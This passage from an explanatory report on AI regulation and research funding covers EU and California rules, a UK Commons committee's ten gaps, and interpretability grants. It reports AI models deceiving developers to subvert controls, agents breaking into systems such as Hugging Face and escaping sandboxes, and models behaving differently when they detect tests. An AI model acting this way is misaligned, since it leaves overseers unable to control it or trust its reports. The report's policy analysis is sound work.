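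The second rule is an ordinary points system, and US lenders have some freedom in explaining even those. The commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods of picking the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. With invented averages, the comparison might look like this:

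| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 26 | 42 |
| Debt | −20 | −12 | −16 |
| Years at address | 4 | 6 | 14 |

She is furthest behind on debt (8 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on income (12 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender could honestly give either as a principal reason for refusing her. Under the network's rule, it isn't even clear how many points she lost because of her debts, since the 16-point penalty depends on the combination of her debts and her time at the address.

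A lender can run this kind of what-if test on a network of any size, as long as the application is a list of facts that the lender can change one at a time. The test is much less helpful if a language model reads free text, such as a letter from the applicant, because there is no fixed list of factors to vary. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but when a hint changes a language model's answer, the model often doesn't mention it. An explanation made up afterwards would not describe the procedure "actually applied", however clear it was. A lender that has to give reasons therefore has a good argument for using a simpler model.

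### Testing, disclosure and incident reports

For the most capable models, the law focuses on the developer's conduct. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls under the strictest rules by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and usually to bring in outside evaluators. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

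Under the Code, a developer that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must report it within two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which were not affected by the delay for high-risk systems. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

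California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

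A developer can meet nearly all of these duties without understanding its model. For example, a critical incident under SB 53 includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. The definition depends on what the model did and what risk this revealed, so the developer can report the incident without knowing why it happened.

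The Code comes closest to requiring understanding where it makes developers justify accepting a risk. They must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which means making predictions about situations they have not tested. In practice, they can offer test results and an argument that the model is not yet capable of causing a catastrophe, as Anthropic did in its risk report. The Code doesn't supply a scientific method for judging whether the justification is right.

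Incident reporting has a more practical weakness, because the deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident. The developer did not learn of the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August, so even a one-hour deadline would not have required a report before then. A duty to search the records of past tests would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

Britain has no comparable law for these models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan had told Parliament in April that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, while its AI Security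 Institute built up evidence on the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Another Commons committee has asked for much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute can see a model before release or that companies will disclose incidents, and it does not settle what happens if the institute and a company disagree about safety.

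The committee had started taking evidence only five weeks earlier. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

Several of the gaps need only legislation, but others depend on science that does not exist yet.

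| What the committee finds missing | Can current science support it? |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Partly. Parliament can choose a limit, but nobody can show that a general-purpose model meets a very low one. |
| Legal powers of access to models | Yes. The obstacles are legal and commercial. |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Partly. Experts can check a company's tests and reasoning but cannot certify that a model is safe. |
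| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Partly. Developers can restrict access and test their sandboxes, but agents have got out of some. |
| Safety evidence before release | It depends on the standard of proof. |
| Mandatory incident reports | Yes, for incidents that somebody notices. |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Yes, though officials would often have to act on uncertain evidence. |
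| Safeguards for irreversible release | Mostly no. People who have a model's weights can often train its safeguards away. |
| Liability and redress | Yes, if victims do not have to prove how the model produced the harm. |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes. |

The demand for evidence before release is the hardest to assess. The committee's summary describes the gap as an absence of "safety-proof evidence". If Parliament required literal proof, no general-purpose model could pass. The AI Security Institute has declined to "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's account of an earlier Commons inquiry.

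A more workable law could require a developer to show either that its model cannot do certain dangerous things or that its safeguards hold up against determined attackers. Tests can support the first claim if the testers try hard to bring out the dangerous abilities. But this evidence gets weaker as models become too capable for the tests to measure, as METR found with Claude Mythos 5, so the standard would be hardest to meet for the models that worry the committee most. Parliament may want this, but if so, it should say openly that it is restricting those models because nobody can measure their risk.

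A liability law could avoid much of this difficulty by having courts ask whether the developer tested for a foreseeable harm and acted on the results. Someone harmed by a model cannot be expected to trace its computation when the developer can't. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot the risks. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator.

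Access and testing achieve little if nobody has the power to act on the results. In a Commons debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Preventing that kind of harm does not require a theory of neural networks. A power to halt deployment would help more, although much of that power would not extend beyond the UK. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and that open-weight models are difficult to control once anyone can download them.

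On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles similar to the committee's: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. The committee's chair published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham said control means that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Developers can work on monitoring and intervention now, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a model does what its developer wants. Burnham also quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

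### Regulating what nobody can describe

Simon and colleagues argue for a theory of deep learning partly on the grounds that "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe". They claim only that this is difficult, and existing laws show that it is possible. Legislators can describe the developer's duties, the system's use or the harm instead of how the network works. A ban on using software to discriminate against borrowers applies equally to a formula and to a network that nobody can interpret.

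The argument is stronger when a law has to identify which models are dangerous. Legislators would ideally name the dangerous property, but nobody can define it well enough, so they use the amount of computing instead. By the formula 6 × N × D, training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, or about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold. Computing appeals to legislators because this comparison is easy to check. But better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so any fixed threshold will gradually miss models it was meant to cover. A good theory might offer a better measure. Until then, legislators can revise the number, and the Commission can already apply the strictest rules to a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

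### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Regulators still approve medicines whose mechanism is uncertain, because they rely mainly on controlled trials. If patients randomly assigned to a drug do better than those given a placebo, that is good evidence that the drug works, even if no one knows how. So ignorance of a mechanism is not by itself a reason to keep a product off the market, and AI developers can fairly make this point.

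The comparison works best for an AI system with one job. A hospital could randomly assign patients' scans to doctors with or without a program that looks for a particular cancer, then compare how many tumours each group missed. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, since people use it for legal advice, programming and emotional support. Connecting it to a bank account or a laboratory also creates risks that the original tests did not cover.

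Drug trials also depend on the drug behaving the same way outside the trial. Researchers don't tell patients or doctors who is getting the real drug, because people's expectations can affect the results, but the drug itself can't detect that it is being tested. Some AI models behave differently when they have clues about a test's purpose, and more tests of the same kind would not correct for that.

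AI can also harm people who never chose to use it, whereas a bad drug mostly injures the people who take it. A regulator can withdraw a drug when reports of side effects come in, but a developer cannot recall model weights that people have already copied. Drug trials miss rare side effects too, and regulators deal with this partly by having patients monitored after a drug is approved. AI regulators could do the same for models that run on the developer's own computers, which the developer can still change or withdraw.

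Medicines show that a government can approve something without knowing how it works, as long as it has trials that resemble real use and can reverse its decision. The most capable AI models often haven't had such trials, and a government can't reverse the release of an open-weight model.

### Waiting, precaution or gathering evidence

Some people respond to the evidence dilemma described in the International AI Safety Report by calling for regulators to wait, and others by calling for early action. Supporters of waiting fear that hasty rules will be expensive and aimed at the wrong problem. This is a strong objection to laws that prescribe a particular technique. If a law in 2024 had required developers to explain their models with sparse autoencoders, companies would now be paying for a method that later did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests.

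A delay leads to better rules only if someone uses the time to find out which duties work. Banks welcomed the delay to the EU's high-risk rules (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the rules demand too much, but she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU merely gave itself more time (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

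A more moderate position is that governments should deal with known risks first. The Tony Blair Institute argues that a British bill on the most advanced models can be justified only alongside more money for existing regulators and a plan for closing known gaps in the law. This is sensible advice for harms like biased lending, but it is a weaker reason to hold back incident reporting for advanced models, because existing regulators could use those reports too.

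The case for precaution is that some mistakes cannot be undone. If a system could escape human control permanently, waiting for proof of the danger would be reckless. More than 70 MPs and peers have asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the government says this is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A ban would need a way to tell when a system was approaching the forbidden level, and current tests are worst at measuring the upper limits of the strongest models. Legislators could set the line well below the danger, but that would forbid some useful and harmless systems. Precaution is easier to apply to the release of a model's weights, because officials can see that the step is irreversible without knowing exactly what the model can do.

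The third option is to start with rules that produce evidence. The earlier example shows how to calculate what such evidence is worth. A government can buy a £1 million safeguard against a £100 million accident, which has a yearly chance of either 0.1% or 5%. If both are equally likely, the expected loss is £2.55 million a year, so the government should buy the safeguard and will gain £1.55 million a year on average. If it could find out the true chance first, it would buy the safeguard only if the chance was 5%, and would gain £2 million a year on average. The information is therefore worth £0.45 million a year.

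Suppose a less worried government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the higher figure is right. Its expected loss is £0.59 million, so it would not buy the safeguard. Finding out which figure is right would still be worth £0.4 million a year, because there is a one-in-ten chance of learning that the safeguard would save £4 million more than it costs. People can therefore support paying for better information even if they disagree about whether to act now.

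This is the best argument for incident reports, access for outside testers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which current science can support. It assumes that the information is honest and arrives in time. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If a developer can decide which findings the public sees, a government may pay for reports and learn little from them. The information also has no value if it arrives after an irreversible accident, so a government that begins by gathering evidence still needs the power to stop a release while it finds out more.

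## What the gaps mean for research funding

Companies do not have some of the evidence that regulators want, so researchers would have to produce it. The US and British governments have funded some of this work, mostly with sums that are small by the AI industry's standards. The work has produced useful lessons about explanations and some good mathematics, but no tool that lets a regulator inspect a large model and judge whether it is safe.

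### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Its teams built explainable models, studied the psychology of explanation and tested the results on users, according to XAITK, the site for the programme's software toolkit. The contractor Charles River Analytics led one team under a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million.

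The team first found that some systems have nothing worth explaining. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe an agent that had learned to play Amidar, a video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. They wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", which implies that the agent would have kept going if the enemy had not been there. Their software produced no sensible explanations. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent, so they tested it by removing enemies or marking parts of the board as already visited. Its score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar positions and could not adapt when those positions changed.

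Many different changes would have altered the agent's decision, as with the refused loan. When flowers die from lack of water, either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them by watering them, but people want to hear only about the gardener. Druce and colleagues had no general method for ranking such explanations.

The team's first trial with people, in the strategy game StarCraft II, was too complicated for a non-expert to grasp in the hour available. In a simpler version that worked, players could hand part of the task to an AI helper. After seeing explanations, they better understood when the helper would do well, and they scored higher. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Many players had started with badly wrong ideas about the helper, partly from years of playing against commercial game software.

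Turek's DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports that about 12,700 people took part in user studies across the programme. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and only if the task was hard enough for people to need help. The effort of reading them could make people perform worse. These lessons are plausible but not final, because the presentation cites an evaluation from May 2019, about halfway through the programme. Some techniques also slightly improved the AI systems themselves. One raised a classifier's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

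XAI therefore produced better evidence about when explanations help people than about how large networks work. It ended before today's chatbots appeared, and its user studies provide little evidence of whether an explanation of a general-purpose model would be true.

### Grants for theory, and what came after

In 2020 the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, a private charity, chose two teams to study the mathematics of deep learning. Each was to receive $10 million over five years, according to NSF. That year the Office of Naval Research also gave a group from seven universities $7.5 million over five years to develop a theory of deep learning based on rigorous principles, according to Rice University's *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning* (2020).

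The effect of these grants is hard to isolate because they went to people who were already producing results, which is a sensible way to fund theory. Peter Bartlett, who studied benign overfitting, directs one of the two NSF–Simons teams, and Mikhail Belkin is a member (Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists both). Belkin published his work on double descent in 2019, before the award.

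The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and defending them against attack. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence organisations, and published a list of research problems in June. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) asks, for example, how to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of actions, without access to the model's internals. It also asks for methods to predict what a model's mechanisms will do under stress. Such methods would be much closer to what a safety investigator needs than explanations of a video game.

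Universities submitted nearly 130 responses. NSF had said the forum that will choose and fund projects would launch in summer 2026, but DARPA's *AI Forge* web page still describes it as something to be established and lists no awards or funding amounts.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, partly from outside partners, for research on making AI systems behave as intended. ARIA, a government agency that funds high-risk research, gave its Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Such a proof also needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. If that model has the wrong capacity for a power line, a proof that software will never overload the line does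 not guarantee that it won't in practice.

| Programme | Sum | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|
| XAI, one team | Nearly $8 million | A four-year contract |
| NSF–Simons theory teams | $20 million | Two five-year awards from 2020, partly private money |
| Office of Naval Research theory team | $7.5 million | A five-year grant from 2020 |
| AI Forge | None listed | Research problems published, no awards listed |
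| Alignment Project | £15 million | The fund at its launch |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | A programme budget |

These figures are contracts, awards and budgets, not records of money spent, and a programme can change or stop before it uses them up. NSF's 2026 budget request included $655 million for artificial intelligence, but that covers all AI research and education, and some of it may overlap with other topics. The two theory teams together averaged $4 million a year, equivalent to about 0.6% of that amount, though NSF has also funded other work on theory.

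### What companies have that universities lack

The corresponding figure for companies would be what they spend on interpretability, evaluation and theory, including salaries and computing. Total spending on AI is a poor substitute because most of it goes on building and running models. But two figures give a rough idea of the difference in scale. Companies made more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford figures quoted in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). In October 2026, companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pledged AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to an American science consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is nearly four times NSF's request for AI, but the pledge is not cash, and it is meant to help scientists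 use AI rather than find out how it works.

Limited computing power was already a problem for XAI. Druce and colleagues wanted to test MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans ahead, but could run it only on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole. Even there, they limited its planning to 50 steps because more would have taken too much computing power. MuZero balanced the pole better than competing systems for up to 50 steps, then lost its lead. The team could not tell how well the method would work with DeepMind's resources.

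A rough calculation shows what a theory grant could buy now. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, so repeating it would take

5.9 × 10²³ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 410,000 hours

and cost about $820,000. One of the NSF–Simons teams could have afforded two such runs a year if it had paid nobody. A single run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, more than the team's whole award. Experiments on training usually need many runs, with one thing changed each time.

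Public computing centres can help with this. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which coordinates access to computing, data and models. Klosowski suggests that universities could also lend each other spare computer time. AI Forge promises university teams computing and access to leading models.

More chips would not give researchers the weights of a commercial model, though, and even the weights would not show how the model was trained. When Besiroglu and colleagues checked the Chinchilla formula, they had to recover the data from the dots in a published plot. A small archive of training results would have made this unnecessary and might have exposed the error two years earlier. Records also matter for safety. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) recommends that anyone using AI for high-stakes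 decisions check whether the system is working on data similar to its training data. This is good advice, but the society notes that the datasets behind modern models are generally not described publicly, so a hospital, for example, usually could not compare its patients with the training data.

Access is probably the cheapest item on this list for a government to obtain, since it could make access a condition of contracts or subsidies. Developers have reason to refuse to share full copies of their weights, because thieves could steal them, but researchers could run experiments on the developers' computers instead. For that to work, the researchers would need to choose their own questions and publish the answers without the developer's permission.

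### Which research should come first

Almost all writing on research priorities calls for more work in every area. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for faster investment in assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the conference behind the document, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Agreement across that group has some value, but researchers tend to favour spending on research, and a list broad enough for all of them to accept is little help to an official who can afford only part of it.

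The document's most practical idea is to look for work that rivals would be willing to share. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but exchange safety information, and Song and colleagues think AI developers could similarly share methods for verifying systems and measuring risks.

The argument for interpretability is mainly about time. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, cites one forecast that understanding models' internals reliably could take five to ten years, and another that AI could reach human level as early as 2027. It recommends that the US government make interpretability a strategic priority, sign research agreements with companies, and favour interpretable systems when it buys AI. The first two proposals are reasonable, but the third is premature because a buyer would need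 a way to rank systems by how interpretable they are, which the memo acknowledges is difficult at present. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones, so a supplier might do well on such a ranking with explanations that show little about its model.

In *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that nobody will ever fully understand the most advanced models, but thinks partial evidence is worth paying for. It would fund both the tracing of exact mechanisms, which it calls precise but impractical, and the study of broad patterns in activations, which it calls practical but imprecise. Funding both seems wise, since methods in this field have often fallen short of expectations.

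Advocates of better measurement point out that experts still disagree about what today's models can do. Maike Osborne, a machine learning professor at Oxford, argues in a Future of Life Institute profile that evidence rarely settles these disputes because it is thin and poorly calibrated. The Royal Statistical Society wants government to invest with universities and industry in new evaluation methods. It bases this proposal on the Health Technology Assessment Programme, which Britain created in the 1990s after medical research had outgrown the methods for judging treatments.

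Statistical methods can be good value for research funders because a better-designed test needs fewer questions. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and another 92%. If each model gets its own random set of questions, each needs about 1,570 before a difference of that size falls outside the usual 95% margin of error. If both answer the same questions, and exactly one model is right on 6% of them, about 570 are enough. The society's case for interpretability is weaker. It writes that OpenAI's research has shown that making models explain their thinking in English leads to deception, and cites a blog post on Medium. The firmer evidence concerns training that penalises suspicious reasoning, not the use of English.

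Another option is to build systems that people can understand from the start. XAI pursued this too, but DARPA's chart of the available methods showed the most accurate ones as the hardest to explain. DARPA labelled the chart "notional", so it showed an assumption rather than a measurement. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the real example of WordNet, a database of words in which people defined every link. It is perfectly interpretable but cannot hold a conversation. The trade-off may be less severe than these examples suggest, since Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to an image network's design also made its neurons much easier to interpret. Testing whether that holds for language models would be a good use of public money, because a developer has little reason to redesign a successful product to find out.

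Theory is the weakest candidate for funding if the aim is to decide next year whether a model is safe, since no theorem can yet do that. It is a stronger candidate as a long-term investment, because it is cheap and a success like the rules for choosing learning rates helps everyone who trains a network. For the next few years, an official with a limited budget would do best to fund evaluation and access first, then interpretability projects whose success somebody can check.

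### The case against spending more

After four years, the XAI programme had shown that explanations sometimes help and had produced a toolkit, but nobody today uses its methods to certify a leading model. Interpretability researchers have since abandoned or scaled back some of their favourite techniques. A funder could reasonably conclude that understanding AI systems is too hard for now.

Negative results have saved others from mistakes. For example, a buyer who knows that an agent which plays well may have memorised its moves will test it on altered versions of the game. Disappointing early results are also a poor guide to what later research can achieve, as the long shortage of American funding for machine translation after the ALPAC report showed. These points do not justify funding every proposal, but they favour grants that require a comparison with a simple baseline and pay researchers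 to publish failures.

A stronger objection to public funding is that companies will pay for whatever works. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did much of the best interpretability research described here, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. DARPA replies that industry neglects the problems on its list because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That claim is too broad for interpretability as a whole, but it is fair for the parts no customer asks for and for long-term work, which Anthropic's team has made a lower priority. Companies also have a conflict of interest when a test might delay their own product. Public money is best spent on research that companies neglect or have a conflict of interest in, and would be wasted on paying a university to repeat what a company is about to publish.

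The newest objection to funding this research now is that AI may soon do it. AI systems already write descriptions of neurons and search models for hidden objectives, and they have proved major open conjectures in mathematics. If they make this research ten times cheaper within two years, a government might get more for its money by waiting. The five-to-ten-year forecast in the Federation of American Scientists' memo also supports waiting, since a five-year grant awarded now could produce results after the systems it was meant to explain are obsolete.

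Shorter grants would deal with some of this, and DARPA plans to revise its list of problems every six months. But cheaper research makes checking more important. DARPA warns that automated explanations could be fluent but false and lead people to trust a system too much, and it wants ways to test whether automated judges are reliable. Those tests will require networks with known answers, planted faults and independent data, all of which are worth building before AI systems start doing the research.

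Theory may change the most. An AI system that proves a theorem about training can supply a proof that a computer checks line by line, so governments may not need to pay mathematicians for many more such proofs. Checking whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a commercial model takes measurements that outsiders cannot make without access to the model and its training records.
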